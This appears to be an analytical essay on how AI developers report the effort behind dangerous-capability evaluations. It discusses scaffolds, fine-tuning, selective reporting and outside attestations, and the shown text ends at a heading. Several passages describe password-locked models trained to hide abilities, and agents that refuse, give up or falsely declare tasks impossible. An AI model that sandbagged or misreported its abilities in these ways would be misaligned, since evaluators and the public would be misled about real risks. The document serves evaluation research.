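*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold, ReAct, was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it started. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap. ReAct did worst with Opus 4.7, but it also had a different web tool from the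 other two, which may explain part of the difference. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

Public leaderboards show gaps of a similar size. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the bugs, a range of about 30 percentage points. The scaffolds don't explain the whole gap, because the teams also differed in effort and skill. This hardly matters to a reader of an effort summary, because the label "agent scaffold" leaves out the team's effort and skill as well as the scaffold's details.

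METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is evidence on the other side. METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about the same in Claude Code as in ReAct, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result. METR suggests that designing the commercial products for a human user who checks in on the work hurt their performance. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

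*AgencyBench* (2026) got a different result for the same model. Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's agent software than in the benchmark's general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios. These findings would be consistent if most competent scaffolds perform about equally well, and large gaps appear mainly when one lacks a useful tool or hinders the model. Readers would then mainly need to know whether the developer's scaffold was competent, which the label doesn't show.

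Two scaffolds can also get the same score by solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published scientific results. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so the model solved 38 of the 39 in at least one scaffold. Some of the disagreement may be luck, since repeated runs in the same scaffold would also differ. But the scaffold also affected how models worked. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified programs and 3% from looking at a figure. In the benchmark's own scaffold, the shares were 21% and 31%.

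Gundlach, Brown and colleagues conclude that to find the most a system can do, evaluators should test the model in several scaffolds and take the best result. They found that switching scaffolds on GAIA, the benchmark Starace used, made some models perform better and others worse. In some other cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. A budget of 2 million tokens could therefore be ample in one scaffold and barely enough in another.

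Scaffolds can also change which model appears more capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently models ranked across different scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the second estimate was very uncertain. A developer that argues its new model is no more dangerous than the last one should therefore check whether the comparison holds in more than one scaffold.

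### The name of a public scaffold

Gundlach and colleagues list what a scaffold can include: tools, rules for shortening the record of earlier work, memory, built-in prompts, written guides to particular kinds of task, calls to other models, and methods such as majority voting. The phrase "agent scaffold" specifies none of these. If a developer names a public scaffold, readers can look these details up, see how other models perform in it, and run it themselves if they have access to the model.

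Outsiders who can read a scaffold's files can also find its faults. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes how one of the official scaffolds for tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, gives the model worked examples that overlap with the test questions. Researchers could find this overlap because they could read the files. If a developer had used the same scaffold and called it "an agent with worked examples", outsiders could not have known that the score might be too high.

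A scaffold's name is not enough without its version and settings. Liu and colleagues found three submissions from different dates that paired the same named scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 bugs. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that upgrading the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so it gave its version of the test a new number. Settings may matter too. On 15 of tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.67 to 0.40 when researchers changed only the option that selects the agent's strategy, though with so few tasks much of the fall could be chance.

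A developer with a private scaffold could also run the same model in a public one and publish both scores. Suppose the private scaffold solves 6 of the 50 hacking tasks in the invented disclosure. If a well-known public scaffold solves 5, the private one is probably at least competent. If the public one solves 11, the developer has missed abilities that anyone could have found. At the prices in AISI's hacking tests, repeating all 1,000 attempts would cost about $2,400, and the comparison would reveal nothing about the private code. A good result would show only that the private scaffold was no worse than one particular alternative, but readers can infer much less from a label.

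### Fine-tuning

The invented disclosure's figure of 5,000 fine-tuning examples doesn't show what the model learned from them, though it looks more informative than "an agent scaffold with tools". Examples of a model agreeing to harmful requests might stop it from refusing while teaching it nothing about hacking. Records of successful break-ins might make it a better hacker. Near copies of the test tasks would raise its score without showing what it could do on new tasks.

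In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argues that companies should test versions trained specifically for a dangerous task, because they will underestimate the risk if they don't find out how capable such training could make a model. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and Adler saw little public evidence that it was following through. OpenAI has since tested specially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. Readers can't tell from the label "custom fine-tuning" whether a company has met Adler's standard, because the label also covers training that only removes refusals.

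One commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because users later improve it with fine-tuning and scaffolds. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't appear to test even those. The objection is a reason to leave a margin for later improvements, but it doesn't excuse a company from testing a version it already has.

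### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers usually can't tell whether fine-tuning has brought out everything a model can do, because they don't know its true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

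In programming, mathematics and explaining faults in code, fine-tuning on 512 high-quality examples worked hardly better than fine-tuning on four, and a single example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches a model less than a full written solution. When explaining faults in code, however, a model fine-tuned on good examples still scored far lower than it did with the password.

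Poor demonstrations held the models back no matter how many the researchers used. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of some of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem is likely to get worse as models improve, because it becomes harder to find people or older models whose demonstrations are better than what the model could produce itself.

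The examples did not have to match the test closely. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and a model whose ability was hidden in both programming and mathematics usually recovered both after training on one. Transfer between subjects in the multiple-choice questions was less consistent. Examples from fields where the researchers had not hidden the ability were not very effective. Developers may therefore be able to train on related public tasks and keep the real test items out of the training data, but they can't assume that data from every field will work.

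Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for correct answers. This requires a way to recognise success, but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never got an answer right, which left little success to reward. For this method, the model's success rate at the start of training is more informative than the number of examples, because a model that failed all its early attempts might have learned nothing from thousands more practice problems.

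These experiments used small models, and the artificial hiding may have been easier to undo than any that arises naturally. In a toy experiment, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that learned to hide it afterwards. The results also cover only abilities that a model already has. Four examples would be a poor test of whether an attacker could use a large dataset to teach it something new. It is therefore unclear whether a developer that reports using 5,000 examples has done enough.

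### A better description of the fine-tuning

The most useful addition would be the model's score before and after fine-tuning, because it shows directly whether the training changed anything. After that, readers need to know who or what produced the examples, since weak demonstrations can cap the result. They also need the relation between the training data and the test items, to judge whether the score is inflated, and the training method, to see which alternatives the developer left untried. A developer could provide all of this in a short passage:

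> *(This example is invented.)* We fine-tuned the model on 5,000 records of successful attempts at public hacking exercises. Professional hackers produced 500 of them, and an earlier version of the model produced the rest. No exercise shared a target program with the test. We trained the model to imitate the records and did not use reinforcement learning. On the test, the model refused 30% of attempts before training and 1% afterwards, and its success rate rose from 4% to 10%. When we trained on only 1,000 randomly chosen records, the success rate reached 9%.

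A reader can use these figures to estimate where the gain came from and what might raise it further. Before training, the model succeeded in 4% of all attempts, or about 6% of those it didn't refuse. If it would have done equally well on the refused attempts, removing refusals accounts for only about two of the six points gained, and the rest probably came from better hacking. Going from 1,000 examples to 5,000 added only one point, so more data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. But an earlier model produced nine-tenths of the records, so demonstrations from skilled people might do better. Reinforcement learning might too, since the model already succeeds often enough for training to reward its successes.

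If the score had stayed at 4%, readers couldn't tell whether the model could do no better or the fine-tuning was poor. To learn more, the developer could use Greenblatt and colleagues' method, which is to train a copy of the model to hide a harmless ability behind a password, apply the same kind of fine-tuning, and publish the share of the ability it recovered. A low share would show that the fine-tuning was weak. A high share would be less conclusive, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover.

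An attacker would learn very little from the invented passage, since training on successful attempts at public exercises is an obvious thing to try. Developers need to be more careful with biology, because even the source of the examples could point to dangerous material. They could still say that specialists wrote the examples and give the scores before and after training, without naming the experiments in them.

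## Can a truthful summary still mislead?

A developer could publish accurate figures for attempts, tokens, staff hours and fine-tuning and still mislead readers about what its model can do, because the result may have depended on a choice that those figures don't cover. Critics of effort summaries can make this point without accusing anyone of lying, since the choice may have been reasonable and the developer may not have known how much it mattered.

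### The virology test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well models can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI's report on o3 gave results for a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress from o1 to o3, although Reed and colleagues point out that the two models differed meaningfully.

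Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may already have been close to their ceiling. The harder format also magnifies small differences. Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 81% of the time. It will get all five right 35% of the time. If it improves to 85% per statement, that figure rises to 44%.

Effort figures would not have helped the reader, because both formats could involve the same number of attempts, token budget and staff hours.

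OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. The two sets of questions also differed slightly. But OpenAI didn't warn in the report that the format might affect the comparison. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for another test, which it had changed from multiple choice to written answers.

The format mattered more for judging progress than for judging whether the models had passed human experts. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Both models scored higher than that in the harder format.

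### Attempts in which the model didn't try

An attempt count can include many attempts in which the model did no useful work. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, full records of what a model wrote and did. They came from nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

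One model refused to do the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually typed its apology into the tool for submitting answers, and the scaffold treated this as a wrong answer and let the attempt continue. The model called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt. The transcripts with refusals ran to about 800 messages, longer than most in the study, so a reader who saw only the message counts would have thought these attempts were among the most thorough. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

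The effect of refusals on the invented disclosure depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose the model refused 300 of the 1,000 attempts. If the refusals were spread evenly, each task still got 14 real attempts instead of 20, which is a modest loss. But if the model refused every attempt at the same 15 tasks, nobody tested its ability on those tasks. They might well be the most dangerous, since dangerous requests are the most likely to trigger a refusal.

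Other models in the review gave up without refusing. Three of them tended to stop using their tools and write long messages declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. AISI had also set reasoning to "high" for every model with a reasoning mode, but two models from one developer hardly used it. A summary that mentioned "high reasoning effort" would have been accurate about the setting but misleading about how much those two models reasoned. In a shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, AISI adds that two of the agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn.

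The review shows that some of the scores were probably too low, but not by how much, because AISI did not rerun the tasks with better prompts or a different scaffold. The newest models rarely gave up, but 31% of the transcripts from one of them contained a warning about the provider's usage policy, so refusals and safeguards were still a possible source of error.

### Why a low score may go unexamined

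*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can find such problems. In one example, the team ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, ten times with the same token cap that AISI used. The score was unexpectedly low, so they read some of the transcripts and found that the model had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway.

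They then searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed many refusals because models phrase refusals in many different ways. They got better results by asking another model to sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. While checking its work, they noticed that some models had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

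The researchers found the refusals because the low score surprised them. A developer that expects or hopes its model will do badly on a test of dangerous abilities has less reason to investigate a low score. It could truthfully publish the score, attempt count and token budget, and readers couldn't tell that nobody had read the failures.

Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own agent tests, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

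### Faulty tasks and strict graders

A model may also do everything right and still fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 models on 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. It measured the probability that a model succeeds in all five attempts, which is much stricter than pass@5.

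Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline policy the agents had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. When Kirgis and colleagues removed all 25, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

This doubling is easy to misread. The models' score of 20.8% on 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 equals 10, so they had earned almost no credit on the faulty tasks. The new score is a better estimate of how often they succeed on tasks that work, but it doesn't show how they would have done on repaired versions of the faulty ones. Similarly, "50 tasks" in the invented disclosure could mean 25 tasks that a perfect hacker could pass and 25 that nobody could.

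Kirgis and colleagues also describe problems in other tests that extra attempts would not have fixed. A scoring bug caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HCAST, a set of tasks from METR. Overly strict limits on numerical answers caused a 17% underestimate of Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. On a hacking test, installing missing Python packages improved performance by 10%.

Reading the transcripts doesn't settle every case. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same airline tasks, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50. Two AI models that reviewed the tasks flagged 35 and 33 as faulty, compared with 25 in the human review. A developer's published count of faulty tasks is therefore a judgement, and readers need to know who made it.

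### Which version of the model?

Like STREAM, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers test each model both with and without its safeguards. Testing with the safeguards mainly shows how well they work, while testing without them shows what an attacker could get by breaking or removing them.

The labels for these versions can be vague. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons-related abilities without explaining how often they still refused. Meta described some hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing. A developer may also train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, which leaves no version that predates the safeguards. It then has to make a special version for the test, and if it does this badly, the model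 could still refuse some requests or be less capable.

Bowen and colleagues show how widely test results for knowledge and compliance can differ. As outsiders, they had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models rarely refuse. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%.

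If a developer had tested only the safeguarded o1 on those requests and counted refusals as wrong answers, the model could not have scored much above 15%, although its knowledge of chemistry was similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI reported results for both versions of o1, and Bowen and colleagues praise it for doing so. With only 39 requests, the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

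### Choosing which results to report

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4.

To measure how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of the same model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was smaller than the margin of error of about 20 points either way. A company that published only the higher score would have reported a real result, but its better ranking would have been luck. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

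Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and it doesn't affect the statistical point that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average.

Companies want high scores on leaderboards, but they may want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, because a high score can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. If a developer runs such a test several times and reports only the lowest score, that score will on average understate the model's success rate. For example, if a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the developer runs it five times on 50 tasks, with one attempt per task each time, the lowest of the five scores will average about 5%. Singh and colleagues did not study tests for dangerous abilities, so their findings are not evidence that companies do this, but any developer that can run a test several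 times and choose which result to publish has the same opportunity.

Readers can compare the effort behind different kinds of test in the same model report. If a developer reports its model's coding score with a large token budget and the best of many answers, but its hacking score with a small budget and one attempt, readers have reason to ask why.

### Dropped settings and reused tasks

Developers can also be selective about which configurations they report. In the earlier example, five configurations scored 4%, 6%, 6%, 10% and 24%. A developer that dropped the last one could truthfully write that it "tested four configurations, and the best scored 10%". Dropping it would be right if the transcripts showed that the model had found the answers online, but wrong if the reason was that it cost too much to run, since a rich attacker would pay for it. Readers can judge whether the omission was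 justified only if the developer lists the dropped configuration with its score and the reason for dropping it.

Tuning prompts on the same tasks that supply the reported score usually makes the score too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this practice "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". If the claim is that a model is not dangerous, the error is on the safe side. The greater risk is that the elicitation looks more effective than it was. Suppose a developer reports that its prompt work raised the score from 4% to 10%, and presents this as proof of skilled elicitation. If the score on fresh tasks rose only to 5%, the prompt work achieved very little.

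Splitting the tasks avoids this but leaves fewer for the reported score. If the developer in the invented disclosure followed the network's advice and set aside 20–30% of its 50 tasks, only 10 to 15 would count toward that score. If the model failed all 15, the 95% upper bound on its success rate across tasks of that kind would be 18%, and if it failed all 10, the bound would be 26%. A developer with few tasks might reasonably report both the score on the full set and the score on the unseen tasks.

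### Padding the figures

Once readers judge developers by effort figures, developers have a reason to raise them, and the number of attempts is the easiest to raise. At $1.20 per million tokens, the highest price consistent with AISI's hacking tests, 19,000 additional attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $228. The developer in the invented disclosure could then report 20,000 attempts, or 400 per task, under a cap of 2 million tokens. Every number would be true, but 95% of the attempts would have stopped at 0.5% of the cap.

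Other figures are nearly as easy to inflate. Staff hours can include meetings and server repairs. A list of 47 jailbreaking techniques can contain ten techniques and 37 small variations on them. Token totals rise whenever a scaffold makes a model reread a long record. All of this can happen without bad faith, as it did with the model that submitted 60,000 answers.

Padding is harder when developers report how many tokens the model used as well as how many they allowed. The median number of tokens per attempt would reveal the 19,000 short attempts, and the share of attempts in which the model refused or gave up would reveal those that were long but unproductive.

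### Would publishing the prompts help?

A full recipe would not reveal most of these choices. For each choice, the table lists a statistic that would reveal it and whether readers could also discover the choice from the final prompts and scaffold code.

| Choice or fault | Figure that would expose it | Visible in the final prompts and code? |
|---|---|---|
| An easier answer format | Scores in both formats | The format, but not its effect |
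| A dropped configuration | Scores of all configurations, with reasons for dropping any | No |
| Tuning on the reported tasks | Score on unseen tasks | No |
| Refusals counted as failures | Share of attempts refused, by task | The rule, but not how often it applied |
| Broken or missing tools | Share of attempts with tool errors | Sometimes |
| Faulty tasks or strict grading | Share of failures that a reviewer would have passed | Only with the tasks and grading code |
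| Testing only a safeguarded version | Scores with and without safeguards | No |

The best reply to the critics is that many of the most important choices are missing from the usual summary because developers publish the wrong figures, not because they withhold their prompts. A table of results under different conditions would have shown the effect of the virology format in two lines, with no risk of helping an attacker.

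Prompts can reveal problems that scores don't. An expert who read the original Naptime prompt might have noticed the missing sentence about exploiting a security flaw. But even a full set of prompts contains only what the testers thought of. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat adequate elicitation as an assumption that developers should state and defend, because it can fail if there are methods the testers don't know about. They think developers may be able to justify it for misuse by people, especially if testers, unlike the public, can fine-tune the model or use a version without safeguards. They see no clear way to justify it for harm that a model might cause on its own, because testers would then need to get close to the true limit of its abilities.

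Outsiders may also be unable to use a recipe they have. Even with the developer's exact prompts, Bowen and colleagues would still have lacked a version of the model without safeguards. If they had run those prompts on the public version, a low score might have reflected only its safeguards.

The critics can fairly reply that a developer also chooses which comparisons to publish in the table. It could include six changes that made no difference and leave out the one that did. Preregistration would limit this. The International Network describes it as documenting and approving the planned experiments, along with a draft report, before testing the model. Testers can't list every prompt in advance, because elicitation is a search, but they can commit to the answer format, the model versions, the treatment of refusals and the unseen tasks, and promise to report every configuration they try. They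 would then have to explain any departure from the plan.

### Low figures and high figures

These problems suggest that low figures for attempts, tokens and time can show that testing was thin, but high figures can't show that it was good. Elicitation needs some minimum of each, but no amount of them guarantees a competent scaffold or a clear prompt.

The first half of the rule needs qualifying, because whether a figure is low depends on what the task requires. Scores on written medical questions had leveled off by a budget of 16,000 tokens. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher with one attempt than it had with 20 attempts under the original prompt. If a model builds a working exploit on its third attempt, the developer knows the model can do it and can stop. Low figures are a problem mainly when a developer uses them to support a claim that its model can't do something difficult.

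The second half is too strong. Three hundred straight failures show, with 95% confidence, that one configuration succeeds at a task less than 1% of the time, provided that the tools worked and the model tried. High figures are also some circumstantial evidence of good testing. Suppose half of all developers test well, and that 90% of these report at least 400 staff hours, as do 45% of the others. A report of 400 hours or more would raise the probability that a developer tests well from 50% to 67%. A lower figure would be more informative, reducing the probability to 15%. The high figure would be weaker evidence if careless developers learned what readers were looking for. If 80% of them reported at least 400 hours, it would raise the probability only to 53%.

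The rule applies better to figures about testers' effort than to figures about their results, which can be positive evidence of quality. A developer might report that its scaffold beat two well-known public ones, that its last five configurations brought no improvement, and that a second team starting from scratch did no better. Testers with a weak method could still pass all three checks if everyone had missed the same idea, but making 19,000 hopeless attempts would not help them pass any of the checks.

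## Can someone check the withheld part without publishing it?

An outside expert who reads a team's prompts and transcripts might notice that the team missed a useful technique, which the published figures won't show. STREAM's exception for sensitive details relies on such a reader. A developer can withhold them without losing credit if its model report states that it gave those specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party supplies an attestation about them. McCaslin and colleagues apply the rule to commercial secrets as well as to details that might help an attacker. Developers can also use it for criteria that the standard doesn't flag as sensitive.

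One sentence from a reviewer about elicitation, such as "we reviewed the elicitation and found it rigorous", would arguably be enough, but it would add little to the developer's own assurance.

### What a useful attestation contains

Readers need to know what the outside party saw. An evaluator who read only the final prompts could judge their wording, but wouldn't know whether the developer had dropped a better configuration. Readers also need to know who had final say over the evaluator's statement, because a developer with a veto can use it to soften criticism. The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can allow for bias and decide whether they want further independent testing.

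An attestation for the invented disclosure might read:

> *(This example is invented.)* We read the final prompts, the scaffold code and 60 of the 1,000 transcripts, chosen at random. We saw a description of the fine-tuning data but not the data itself, and we could not run the model. Two of the 60 attempts failed because of a broken tool. We expect that a skilled attacker with the same budget would get a higher score, mainly by giving the model a debugger, which the developer did not have time to try. The developer did not pay us. It could remove confidential details from this statement but could not change our conclusions, and it removed one detail that did not affect them.

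This reveals no prompts or data. From the two failures in 60, a reader can infer with 95% confidence that broken tools spoiled no more than about 10% of all attempts. The remark about the debugger, which few developers would choose to publish themselves, matters more because it means a skilled attacker might score higher.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss

A 2025 case shows what an outside review can add to a developer's own disclosure. In August of that year, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not undo. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The paper assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills and a computing budget of, for example, over a million dollars, but who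 could not train such a model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues disclosed a good deal about how they trained gpt-oss. One stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from four public datasets, which they name, and several internal ones, which they describe. They also had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 challenges from public competitions. This is much more informative than a bare count such as "5,000 examples", although they gave only high-level details to avoid instructing attackers, and did not release the fine-tuned weights.

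The fine-tuned biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. The hacking model scored below o3 throughout. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. There is a corresponding threshold for hacking. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below "High" too.

Some of the effort figures support that conclusion. In hacking, three further techniques each added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated a pass@k curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. But the hacking model often failed by wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or abandoning promising approaches, and a better scaffold might fix some of these faults. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge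 that their scaffolds were basic and that their training data was limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

### What METR's review added

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. According to the gpt-oss model card, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) published its own account on 23 October, well after the release. It had made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation, and marked six of the 17 as highly urgent.

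| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance, and retested every model |
| Fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with errors inserted by o3 |
| Plot scores against computing power for biology and hacking tests | Provided a plot for one test |
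| State the assumed attacker's computing power, skills and data | Added a description |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Publish clear criteria for "High", and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. Its table lists eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented. OpenAI had counted nine, and the partly addressed recommendation may explain the difference.

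METR's review showed public readers how much depended on ProtocolQA, which they couldn't have learned from the effort figures. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three of the four biology tests, so weak elicitation on ProtocolQA could have changed the conclusion. The fine-tuning data most relevant to that test was added late. Wallace and colleagues say they built the dataset because early experiments showed that protocols were the model's weakest area, while METR lists it as a response to its advice. Both may be true, but only METR's account shows that the draft plan had a gap on the test that mattered most. Even with the extra data, gpt-oss stayed below the experts, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more credible than it would have been without the review.

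The two accounts also disagree about the criteria for "High". In the model card, OpenAI lists them among the recommendations it implemented and says that it clarified them, so someone who read only the card would think the matter was settled. But METR reports that when it asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, and did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

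OpenAI gave reasons for declining some recommendations. When one reviewer suggested applying best-of-N scaffolding to every test, OpenAI said it expected little benefit from full reruns. That is plausible for hacking, where a similar method had helped only slightly. But Wallace and colleagues list a form of best-of-N among the techniques that might have raised their scores, so it was still unclear whether full reruns would have helped on the other tests.

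METR says it received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. Its list of materials does not include the data itself or access to gpt-oss. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out work such as a long search for better scaffolds.

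METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its text. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. When discussing the missing criteria, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because drafts were confidential. Readers at least know that text was removed and what it was about. METR reports what became of its recommendations but does not say whether the elicitation was good enough, leaving readers to judge whether a well-funded attacker could have done better.

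### Redactions in the Frontier Risk Report

METR had more control over its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR again had to draw public conclusions from secret evidence, though not about elicitation. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of private information. METR wrote each company a confidential report, agreed with each what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

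METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This attestation is useful because it gives readers an outsider's opinion of how much the missing material matters, which they can't get from the redactions alone.

METR also describes the weaknesses of the arrangement. It noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, a subjective judgement, and some interesting details that supported its claims were removed without a note. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers of a favourable report can't tell whether a company with worse results did so. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

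METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The main issue is access rather than money, since an evaluator that loses access can't do the next review. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

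METR stands by its conclusions, but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. One such standard could be to name the participants at the start, so that none could drop out unnoticed. Another could be to publish the text's revision history. METR (2026) did something like this in May, when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that it expected Anthropic to revise. It published an original and an updated review, each with an appendix on the process and on the differences between the two.

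### Redacted prompts and random transcripts

Developers can also publish a redacted sample of the withheld material. STREAM asks for at least one sample question and answer from each test, and lets developers black out the dangerous parts. In its example text, a fictional developer hides the name of a pathogen and the steps of a protocol, but gives the number of hidden steps and their approximate length. The developer also reports that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know its difficulty is typical of the test.

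The same approach would work for many elicitation prompts. General instructions, such as to make a plan or check for errors, are usually harmless, and a basic omission would appear there. Even a redacted version of the original Naptime prompt would have exposed its missing instruction. Redaction is less useful when the skill lies in the specialist content, because a biologist can't assess redacted advice.

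Transcripts picked at random by an outsider are much more informative than ones picked by the developer, which will naturally choose good ones. If 5% of the 1,000 attempts in the invented disclosure had a serious fault, 20 random transcripts would include at least one faulty attempt 64% of the time, and 60 would include one 95% of the time. Most people couldn't safely be given transcripts of successful attacks, but an evaluator or regulator could read them and publish the number of faults.

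### A fingerprint of the recipe

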